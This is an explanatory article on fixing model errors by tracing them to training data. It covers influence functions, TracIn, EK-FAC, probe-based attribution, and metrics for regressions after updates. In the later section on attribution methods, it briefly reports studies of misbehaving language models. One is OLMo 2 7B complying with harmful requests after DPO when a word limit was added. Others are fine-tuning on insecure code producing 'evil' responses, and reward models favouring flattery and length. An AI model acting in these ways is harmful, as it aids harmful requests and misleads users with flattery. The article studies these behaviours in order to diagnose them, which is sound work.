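# Debugging Models Through Their Training Data: Fixing Specific Errors While Preserving Overall Performance

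## What does it mean to debug a model through its training data?

Training-data debugging means fixing a machine-learning model's errors by finding and changing the training examples that contribute to them. The word "debugging" comes from software, where a programmer traces a wrong result to faulty lines of code, edits them and runs the program again. Chakarov, Nori and colleagues pointed out in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) that machine-learning programs have relatively little code and a great deal of data. Their developers therefore have to look for many of the faults in the data.

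In their example, a fictional developer, Alice, trains a model to tell pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals. It does well on most test pictures but classifies a small car as an animal. The script that collected the training pictures had labelled all five cars in the set as animals, though the learning code itself has no bug. Alice cannot find the error by working backwards through the program, because every number in the trained model depends on every training picture. Flipping the label of one picture and retraining doesn't change the result, which changes only when she flips the labels of several cars together.

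The car's misclassification is the target error, the mistake the fix is meant to remove. Any other change the fix makes to the model's behaviour is a side effect.

### How a model learns from examples

A training example pairs an input with the output the developer wants, such as an email with the label "spam" or a question with a good answer. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple digit classifier has a few thousand parameters, and a large language model has billions.

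The loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss over all n examples small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

Here ℓ(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example zᵢ. The search proceeds in gradient steps, each of which replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L gives how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting it moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. An example with a wrong label enters the sum in the same way as any other. Because all the examples act on the same parameters, a step that improves the answer to one input will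 usually shift the answers to others.

Language models are trained in several rounds. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training of a working model, normally on much less data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts with the desired responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but counts only the response tokens, and that it typically takes steps ten to a hundred times smaller.

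Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. A developer can first train a reward model, which gives each response a score r, using the loss −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the better response scores 2 higher. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

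Retraining from scratch means discarding the parameters and repeating the whole training process on the changed data. This is trivial for a spam filter but rarely the first choice for a language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining its open model of 32 billion parameters took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 GPUs. The later stages (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) took about nine days, and the whole run cost an estimated $2.75 million. A developer who suspects the SFT data can therefore repeat only the last stages at a fraction of the price, while one who finds a fault in the pretraining text must choose between an expensive rerun and correcting the existing model. Even the data for the later stages is too large to read by hand. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, counts 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference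 pairs.

### The repair loop

Repair starts when someone notices a failure, for example through a user complaint, a monitoring alert or a failed test. One bad answer may be an accident, so the developer gathers a failure set, a collection of inputs on which the model makes the target error. Keeping part of this set out of the search that follows is sensible, because otherwise the final test would cover only the cases that guided the fix.

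The next step is to find the training examples behind the failures. Training data attribution methods score examples by how much they contributed to a given behaviour. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates how the model's output would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. These scores can only suggest which examples are responsible. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reviews studies showing that, in large language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers actually reweight or filter the data.

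The developer then corrects for the suspect examples in one of five ways. Alice could delete the five mislabelled cars, but then her training set would contain no cars. She could reweight them, so that they count for less in the average loss. She could relabel them as vehicles, which takes a little human effort and leaves her with five good examples. She could rewrite them, which means altering their content, and this would make sense if the pictures themselves were damaged. Or she could leave them unchanged and add enough correctly labelled cars to outweigh them.

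After changing the training data, she retrains the model, either from scratch or from an intermediate checkpoint, and runs two sets of tests. The failure set shows whether the target error is gone, and regression tests show whether everything that worked before still works. If either result is bad, she starts the loop over.

### What can be wrong with the data

Researchers have studied wrong labels more than any other data fault. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) separates random noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, from noise that favours one class. The difference matters for repair because random mistakes stand out from the labels of similar examples, whereas systematic ones, like Alice's cars, are consistent enough for a model to learn them as a rule.

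A training example can have a correct label but a corrupt input. In *Complaint-Driven Training Data Debugging at Interactive Speeds*, Flokas, Wu and colleagues describe an online clothing retailer whose image model may make errors because of noisy pictures, incorrect metadata or bad labels. For tabular data alone, *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists 35 types of error and error indicator, grouped as missing, incorrect and redundant data.

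Missing cases are harder to spot because every remaining record may be accurate. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) deliberately created this problem in the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, using a model that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving three returns among four children, and the model began to misclassify many of the children in the test set. The four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Those scores helped locate the problem, but the right fix was to restore the missing children rather than delete the remaining four.

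A misleading correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which some pictures of benign lesions contain coloured patches. A model can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless, even though the diagnoses in the data are correct. The researchers cleaned the pictures by covering the patches with skin from the same photograph.

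The training signal in preference data can also favour something nobody intended. Annotators choose longer responses more often than shorter ones, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality and that later training amplifies this bias. Each judgement in such a dataset may be defensible on its own. The fault is in the proportion of judgements that favour longer responses, so searching for individual bad examples may find nothing.

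### Errors that no change of data will fix

Chakarov and colleagues noted that a model trained on good data can still give wrong answers because of bugs in the learning code, poorly chosen input features or bad settings. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, described three cases in which a model gets a known answer wrong although all the training labels are correct. The model may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary, or so flexible that it fits the noise near an uncertain boundary. Or the training data may contain too few examples from the region in question, which adding examples could fix but relabelling could not. When they ran their own repair tool on these cases, it flagged examples that had nothing wrong with them. A developer who checks the flagged examples and finds them all correct should start to suspect the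 model or the training procedure.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues from learning theory that training objectives would lead a language model to generate some errors even if its training text contained none. If so, cleaner data may lower the rate of confident falsehoods but cannot reduce it to zero.

### Early systems

Statisticians had used influence measures since the 1970s to find the data points that dominate a fitted line. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017, and in one experiment they tested them on data repair. They flipped the spam label on a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, then simulated an inspector who checks emails one by one and corrects any flipped label. Ranking the emails by influence, here the estimated effect of each email on the model's loss on that same email, repaired the dataset after fewer checks than ranking by highest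 loss or picking at random, and this result held over 40 repeats. The setting was favorable, though, because the model was small and linear, the mistakes were scattered at random, and the aim was to clean the whole dataset rather than fix a particular model error.

DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), a 2018 system by Zhang and colleagues, starts with a few items whose labels an expert has verified. It searches for the smallest set of label changes that would make a model trained on the changed data classify the trusted items correctly. A person then checks the proposed changes. In one test, a neural network labelled blurred copies of 400 handwritten digits, to imitate an annotator with poor eyesight, and got 133 wrong. Using 160 trusted digits, DUTI proposed the correct label for more than half of the 133 in fewer than 200 suggestions. In a second test, on loan applications, it found wrong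 labels more accurately than influence functions did. But a label counted as wrong in that test if it disagreed with a classifier trained on older applicants, whose predictions the researchers treated as the truth. DUTI was also slow because it retrained the model at every step, and it could handle only a few thousand examples.

Both methods assume that somebody can look at individual predictions or labels, but users often see only a total on a dashboard. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes a marketing company that scrapes its clients' shopping sites to predict which customers will leave. When a client adds a check-out step, the scraped training data becomes corrupted and a count on a chart suddenly drops. Given a complaint such as "this number should be higher", the paper's system, Rain, searches for the smallest set of training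 records whose deletion would resolve it. Trying every subset of n records would take up to 2ⁿ rounds of training, so Rain instead trains the model, ranks the records by their estimated effect on the complaint, deletes the top ones and repeats.

Rain did best on systematic errors, which the spam experiment had not covered. Wu and colleagues took a model that matches publication records and mislabelled half of its "match" examples as "no match". On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the corrupted records, Rain scored 0.99, against 0.35 for ranking by loss and 0.30 for an influence ranking that ignored the complaint. The mistakes were so numerous and consistent that the model had begun to fit them, and they no longer stood out. Rain lost this advantage when the researchers labelled every email containing "http" as spam, scoring only 0.12. It also did poorly when the complaint pointed in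 the wrong direction.

Rain could only delete training examples. In 2022, Flokas and colleagues added the ability to correct them, because deletion does harm where examples are scarce and cannot fix some errors at all. They also cut the search time for a network of 1.5 million parameters from over a minute to about a millisecond.

Most of these experiments measured how many planted mistakes a method could find. A developer with a model in use also has to worry that fixing one error will make the model worse elsewhere. Chakarov and colleagues' 2016 tool ranked labels by how likely they were to have caused an error. Accuracy on separate validation data rose as they changed the top-ranked labels, then began to fall as they continued down the list. Preference data gives a sharper example. Bu and colleagues (2025), whose findings *Reward Bias Substitution* summarises, weakened a reward model's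 bias towards long answers by balancing the lengths of responses in the training data. But overall accuracy fell, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) had a milder outcome when it added counterexamples against several such biases. Reward models moved closer to human judgement on vagueness and jargon, but slightly further from it on flattery.

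## How is a fix weighed against the errors it causes?

To weigh a fix, a developer runs the old and new models on the same inputs and compares their answers, because the new model's accuracy alone doesn't show which answers changed. The developer can then count how many target errors are gone and see what happened to the other answers.

### Success on the target error

The success rate is the share of target errors that are correct after the fix:

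success rate = inputs in the failure set that the new model gets right / all inputs in the failure set

The old model scores zero on this measure by definition. The same ratio is more informative when computed on held-out failures, the ones the developer kept out of the search. Suppose a support chatbot mishandles 200 refund questions, and the developer searches the training data using 150 of them and holds out the other 50. If the new model gets 141 of the 150 right (94%) but only 20 of the 50 (40%), it has learned those particular questions but little about refunds in general.

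Researchers don't always make this second check. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) tests a repair method that trains the model for up to 50 extra steps on the examples with the most influence on one wrong answer. A repair counted as a success if it corrected that answer. The paper acknowledges that it did not distinguish similar inputs from unrelated ones, so its success rates don't show whether a repair also fixed other cases of the same error.

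### Damage elsewhere

Suppose a developer runs the old and new models on 10,000 test inputs, some of which show the target error. The old model gets 9,200 right and the new one gets 9,260 right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,080 | 120 |
| Old model wrong | 180 | 620 |

The 180 inputs that went from wrong to right are positive flips, and the 120 that went from right to wrong are negative flips. The net gain of 60 correct inputs raises accuracy by 0.6 points. Average accuracy is a poor measure of damage because it would have risen by the same amount with 60 positive flips and no negative ones, or with 700 positive and 640 negative.

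The negative flip rate counts the damage directly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define it as a share of all test inputs:

negative flip rate = negative flips / all test inputs = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

Every negative flip is an error of the new model, so this rate can never exceed the new model's error rate. That makes it hard to compare across models: 1.2% is mild for a model that is wrong 30% of the time and severe for one that is wrong 1.5% of the time. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, therefore divide one by the other:

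negative flip impact = negative flip rate / new model's error rate = 1.2% / 7.4% = 16.2%

In other words, about one in six of the new model's errors is one that the old model did not make.

Retention is the share of other test predictions that a fix leaves unchanged. If we count all 10,000 inputs for simplicity, retention is at most (9,080 + 620) / 10,000 = 97%, and lower if some of the 620 wrong answers changed to different wrong answers. The 180 corrections among the 300 flips lower retention just as the 120 new errors do. Retention would therefore rank a fix that only broke 120 right answers (98.8%) above one that only made the 180 corrections (98.2%). Retention is also harder to measure for generated text, because two good answers rarely match word for word and somebody has to decide what counts as unchanged.

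Retention has the advantage that a developer can compute it on unlabelled inputs from real users, because it doesn't require correct answers. A sudden fall in retention is a reason to inspect the changed answers, which is the only way to tell whether the changes are bad. The test set also has to be large enough to detect a low negative flip rate. The 2023 influence-function paper measured retention on 50 inputs, and a negative flip rate of 1.2% would be less than one input in a set of that size.

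### What happens when models change version

Some negative flips occur even when the data is unchanged. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if the flips split evenly. Cai and colleagues found the same effect in programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Changing only the random seed produced negative flips on about 3.5% of sentences, and these made up a tenth of the new model's errors. A developer who retrains from scratch can therefore get a baseline by also retraining once on the unchanged data. Only flips beyond that baseline are evidence against the data change.

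Recent studies of language models have found much larger numbers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the new model failed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that the old one had solved.

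Sheng and Lu report the first loss as a negative flip rate of 29.3%, because they divide by the number of questions the old model answered correctly. Dividing by all 3,000 questions gives 12.2%. The choice makes little difference for an accurate model (1.3% versus 1.2% in the 10,000-input example) but a large difference for a weak model, so readers have to check which denominator a paper uses.

The same ambiguity affects a study of commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and kept the prompts fixed while switching to newer versions of the models. Moving from Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite improved accuracy, but 5.7% of judgements went from right to wrong. The figure was 2.3% for the move from Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash. For the move from GPT-4o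 Mini to GPT-5 Mini, it was 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct judgements, but their accuracy figures add up only if it is a share of all judgements, in which case the newer model got wrong about half of the judgements the older one got right.

Some of these flips could be luck, since a model that guesses will sometimes guess right the first time and wrong the second. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each and counted only changes too large for random variation to explain. Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5 on 306 questions and worse on 254, for a net gain of 2.8 points. The median shift on these questions was nine answers in ten. The changes also clustered by subject. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse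 in law, while Llama 3.1 did worse in physics than Llama 3. A company with a legal product that upgraded because of the higher average could have ended up with a worse model for its purpose.

Cacioli's results also cast doubt on flip counts from a single run. For the Llama update, a single-run comparison missed 179 of the 425 questions that had really changed, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were noise. Running each input several times gives a more reliable count.

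A new model version differs from the last in far more than a few training examples, so a targeted fix should normally cause fewer flips than these updates did. Still, the studies show that a rise in average accuracy is poor evidence that a model kept its earlier correct answers.

### The price of a new error

In the 10,000-input example, the fix removes 180 errors and adds 120. Its harm and benefit are equal when a new error is 180 / 120 = 1.5 times as harmful as an old one. If new errors are more harmful than that, the fix does more harm than good despite the higher accuracy.

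New errors can easily do more harm than the ones a fix removes, because users learn where a model fails and stop checking it where it doesn't. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

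To test the idea, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which an AI adviser labelled 150 objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every label would break even on average. Workers could profit only by learning where it failed, for example on blue squares.

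Halfway through, the researchers switched some workers to an adviser that was right 85% of the time. Teams did better if the new adviser failed only on some of the objects the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares. If it failed on objects the old one had got right, they did worse than teams that had kept the 80% adviser. Performance settled again after the switch, so frequent updates would probably do more harm than a single one. The game had a simple error pattern and gave instant feedback, which users of a language model rarely get. It therefore shows that a more accurate update can make a team worse, but gives little idea of how large the effect would be in practice.

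The 2019 paper also defines a compatibility score, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. In the 10,000-input example it is 9,080 / 9,200 = 98.7%. When Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and their replacements on 5,000, the scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score was for predicting deaths in hospital, where the new model was better overall but made errors on 60% of the cases the old model had got right.

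A general rule has to allow for how often each input occurs and how serious each error is. Let p(x) be how often input x occurs in use, and let c_old(x) and c_new(x) be the costs of the two models' answers to it, with a right answer costing nothing. The change in expected cost is then:

ΔC = Σ p(x) · [c_new(x) − c_old(x)]

The fix is worthwhile if ΔC is negative. A new error should count for more where users no longer check the model's output, because it does more harm there. ΔC also includes inputs that the model gets wrong both before and after the fix, since a harmless mistake may have turned into a dangerous one.

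The weights can change whether a fix is worthwhile. Developers often add known failures to their test sets, so the target error is more common there than in real use. Suppose that 150 of the 180 corrections concern the target error, and that this error is five times as common in the test set as in real use. Those 150 corrections then count as 30, which, added to the other 30, makes 60 corrections against 120 new errors. The fix would then be worthwhile only if each target error did more than three times as much harm as an ordinary one.

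Costs also differ between users. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) followed up the 2019 work in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* and pointed out that an update can improve a system overall while making it worse for particular people. Many of those affected by updates to a hosted language model are companies that have built products on it. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers may update such models without changing the address customers use to reach them, and they rarely disclose which behaviour got worse. The provider seldom knows p(x) or c(x) for each customer's product, so a fix that passes the provider's cost test may still fail a customer's.

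### The trade-off curve

A developer can usually fix the target error more often by accepting more damage elsewhere, for instance by training longer on the corrected examples or weighting them more heavily. Each training setting is a point on a graph of success on the target error against performance elsewhere. The Pareto frontier is the set of settings that no other setting beats on one axis without doing worse on the other.

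Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, gives a full set of numbers for fixing a model that answered multiple-choice questions about images even when they had no valid answer. Zhang's method leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier that replaces its answer with "none of the above" when a question appears unanswerable. A "loss budget" limits how many correct answers the classifier may override on a separate calibration set. Zhang compared this method with two kinds of further training on examples of correct abstention: ordinary SFT and EmbLoRA, which also gives the model a signal of how well the image and text match. The damage columns below refer to 5,626 answerable questions.

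| Method | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Override, 0% budget | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Override, 0.5% budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Override, 1% budget | 82.9% | 70 | 0 |
| EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary SFT | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

EmbLoRA looks almost harmless if judged by accuracy, which drops only 0.37 points. But the override at a 0.5% budget abstains correctly more often and loses 54 fewer right answers, though it cannot correct any wrong ones. Neither the override at a 1% budget nor ordinary SFT is better outright, and the choice depends on how much a lost answer matters. The ranking may also change with the test data. On new images, ordinary SFT lost 4 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones across 912 answerable questions, and it abstained correctly more often than the override at a 0.5% budget.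 The override can also exceed its budget, as it did in the main test, where it lost 1.24% of the answers at a 1% budget.

Comparing two methods at one setting each can't show which is better, because the difference may come from the settings rather than the methods. If method A removes 90% of target errors with a negative flip rate of 3%, and method B removes 80% with a rate of 1%, A might do better or worse than B when tuned to a 1% rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) gives an example. Many researchers had reported that SFT makes models forget earlier skills, and a rival method, in which the model learns from its own outputs, seemed to preserve them better. When both methods were tuned for retention as well as for the new task, SFT was highly competitive. Much of the forgetting came from pushing for the last small gain on the new task.

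A fairer comparison holds the damage equal and then measures target success. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget specific knowledge, already has a way to do this. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) first brings every method to the same performance on the knowledge the model should keep, then compares how much each has removed. *GRU* (2025) makes this adjustment by blending the model's parameters from before and after unlearning, and compares methods at retention levels of 85%, 90% and 95%. The same approach would suit data fixes, including those that use the method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) or other training methods designed to reduce negative flips.

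Another option is to vary one setting, plot the resulting trade-off curve and report the area under it, as *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) does. This gives a convenient single number, but when two methods' curves cross, the method with the larger area may be worse at the level of damage a developer can accept. A developer who can accept losing 0.5% of right answers should compare the methods at 0.5%.

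## How do developers find the training examples behind an error?

The direct way to measure the effect of one training example is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Testing n examples this way takes n extra training runs, which is impractical for the 2.1 million SFT examples behind Olmo 3. Training data attribution methods estimate the effect instead. Some use gradients to work out how an example changed the model's parameters, while others search for examples that resemble the unwanted behaviour.

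### The influence function

The influence function starts from a trained model whose parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss L(θ). Koh and Liang derive it by giving one training example z a little extra weight ε and working out where the minimum moves. The new parameters θ̂_ε minimise

L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ)

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇L(θ̂_ε) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

Call the shift in parameters Δ = θ̂_ε − θ̂. For a small shift, the gradient of L changes roughly in proportion to Δ:

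∇L(θ̂_ε) ≈ ∇L(θ̂) + HΔ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. It gives the curvature of the loss, or how fast the gradient changes as each parameter moves. The term ∇L(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. Leaving out the terms that contain both ε and Δ, which are much smaller than the rest, gives

HΔ + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

This shift changes the loss on a test input by about ∇ℓ(z_test, θ̂)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the test input:

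I(z, z_test) = −∇ℓ(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

A positive score means extra weight on z raises the test loss, so z is harmful. Deleting z lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n. Some papers use the opposite sign.

The training gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) describes how strongly, and in which direction, the example pulls on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example that the model fits well and large for one with a high loss, so wrong labels often get extreme scores. The test gradient gives the direction in which the test loss rises. The inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the data, because the same pull moves the parameters farther in directions that few other examples constrain. Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving it out on a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7 and every 1 appeared to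 hurt, when many of the harmful images were actually 7s.

For example, a model with one parameter predicts y as θx, and its loss is half the squared error. The true rule is y = 2x, but one of the four training examples, at x = 2, has the label 9 instead of 4, so the best fit is θ = 3 instead of 2. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2.5. On the test input x = 1, the model predicts 3 instead of 2, so the loss is 0.5 and the test gradient is (3 − 2) · 1 = 1. The mislabelled example has a gradient of (6 − 9) · 2 = −6, and its influence is −1 · (1/2.5) · (−6) = 2.4.

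| Training example | Gradient | Influence | Predicted change in test loss if deleted | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 (occurs twice) | 1 | −0.4 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| x = 2, y = 4 | 4 | −1.6 | +0.40 | +0.89 |
| x = 2, y = 9 (wrong label) | −6 | +2.4 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

The scores identify the mislabeled example and all have the correct signs, but one prediction is less than half the true size. Another is impossible, because a loss of 0.5 cannot fall by 0.6. The formula is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and deleting one example in four is a large change.

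With more data, the estimates can be very accurate. Koh and Liang trained a simple digit classifier on 55,000 images, then deleted influential images one at a time and retrained it after each deletion. The actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was still 0.86 across the 100 most influential images.

With p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, which makes it hard to compute for larger models. Koh and Liang never compute it in full. They solve for the product H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_test, θ̂) once per test input, then take its dot product with each training gradient.

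### TracIn

TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. A gradient step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z, θ), which lowers the test loss by about η times the product of the test gradient and the training gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, the step helped. TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints θ_t:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ η_t · ∇ℓ(z_test, θ_t)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θ_t)

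Here a positive total means the example helped. In the one-parameter model, with a learning rate of 0.01, the mislabelled example scores 0.01 · 1 · (−6) = −0.06 at the final checkpoint, so it looks harmful. But at an early checkpoint with θ = 0, the test gradient is −2 and the example's gradient is −18, which gives a score of +0.36. A developer who had saved only these two checkpoints would get a total of +0.30 and conclude that the mislabelled example helped. The example did pull θ in the right direction early on, but the other three examples would have done that without it.

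### EK-FAC and other methods for language models

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the influence function affordable for language models by simplifying the Hessian. It first ignores interactions between parameters in different layers. The score then becomes a sum over layers, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write as

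I(z, z_test) ≈ −Σ ∇ℓ_k(z_test)ᵀ H_k⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(z)

where k is the layer and the minus sign follows the convention used above. Even one layer's Hessian is too big to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its Hessian has about 280 trillion entries.

EK-FAC therefore builds an approximation from two much smaller matrices, with about 34 million entries in total. One records how the layer's inputs vary together across the training data, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then corrects its curvature estimate by measuring the average squared gradient along each direction given by the matrices' eigenvectors. Inverting the Hessian then only requires dividing by one number per direction, after adding a small constant to each number for stability. The developer can reuse the fitted matrices for any later error in the same model,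 though scoring still requires computing the gradient for every training example.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) describes a method that takes less compute and starts from a single generated text. Developers make two copies of the model, then train one for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. The training examples whose loss differs most between the copies are the suspected sources of the text.

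To check the ranking, they took one gradient step on the top ten examples and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the change was 78%. It was 57% for examples chosen by BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, and 9% for both random examples and those chosen by TrackStar, a gradient method. BM25 did better when they used only the top example. A drawback for debugging is that the method ranks examples by the absolute size of the difference, so its scores don't show whether an example encouraged or discouraged the output.

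### Methods that do not use gradients

A language model turns a text into activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute as it processes each token. An activation probe uses them to recognise a behaviour. To find the source of flattery, for instance, a developer collects some responses that flatter and some that don't, averages the activations over each response and fits a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights define a direction w. The score of training example x is how far its average activation h(x) lies in that direction, compared with the dataset's mean μ:

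s(x) = w · (h(x) − μ) / ‖w‖

A related method compares activations before and after training. The developer runs both versions of the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour and averages the shift in activations. Training examples whose own activations shift in a similar direction get high scores. The method suits errors that appear at a known stage of training. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studied such a case in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT the model refused harmful requests, but after DPO it complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

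*Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) combines such directions with the influence function. It replaces the gradient of the loss on one test answer with the gradient of a concept, such as the direction of a probe for "evil" responses, because a score based on one answer often picks out training examples that share its words. For a question about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions picked out training text about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence picked out text about oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories.

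In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with four kinds of bad fine-tuning data, including insecure code and bad medical advice, the method separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did. Training on all the insecure code produced a model with an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on only the most influential 10–20% could raise the score to about 10%. Simple probes ran over 20 times faster and did about as well when the training data resembled the test questions, but gradients were more reliable when the two differed a lot. Probes also work on the model before fine-tuning, so developers can use them to screen data before training on it.

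The simplest method is to give a language model a description of the behaviour and ask it to grade each training example, say from −5 (works against the behaviour) to +5 (encourages it). The grader doesn't need access to the trained model's parameters and can explain its grades. But it has to read the whole dataset again for each new behaviour, and the result depends on how the developer words the instructions.

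Judges and probes measure whether an example resembles the behaviour, not whether the example caused it. They can miss a fault that no single example displays. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, a judge would not have flagged the four remaining children, because their records were accurate.

### Why influence scores can mislead

Influence functions do estimate a cause, but their estimates rest on assumptions that large neural networks break. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa and colleagues examine five of them:

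1. The final parameters are a smooth function of an example's weight. The usual proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks lack. Schioppa and colleagues proved that a suitable solution still exists near the original one, provided the Hessian has an inverse.
2. Inverting the Hessian is numerically safe. In practice, most of a network's curvature values are close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies small errors. Using only the directions with the most curvature largely solves this.
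3. The path of training doesn't matter. The influence function finds a solution near θ̂, but actual retraining may end up somewhere else. TracIn addresses this by following the path.
4. The effects of training steps simply add up. TracIn gives the same total whatever the order of the steps, although changing one step changes the starting point of every later one. Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term.
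5. The shift in parameters stays proportional to the change in weight. They found no remedy for this one, because the assumption fails as training goes on.

The last problem follows from how two training runs drift apart. Suppose both start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but one gives a few examples extra weight ε. After T steps, the distance between their parameters satisfies

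‖θ_ε,T − θ_0,T‖ ≤ C · ε · S · (1 + e^(2AS))

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. C measures how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A measures how sharply the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. The exponential term soon dominates. With A = 50 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it is 2.7 after 1,000 steps and 148 after 5,000.

A bound only limits how far apart the runs can drift, so Schioppa and colleagues also measured the distance between them. They gave extra weight to 16 training examples and continued training two models. BERT, a small language model, trained on film reviews, and ResNet, an image classifier, trained on small photographs. For both models, the distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

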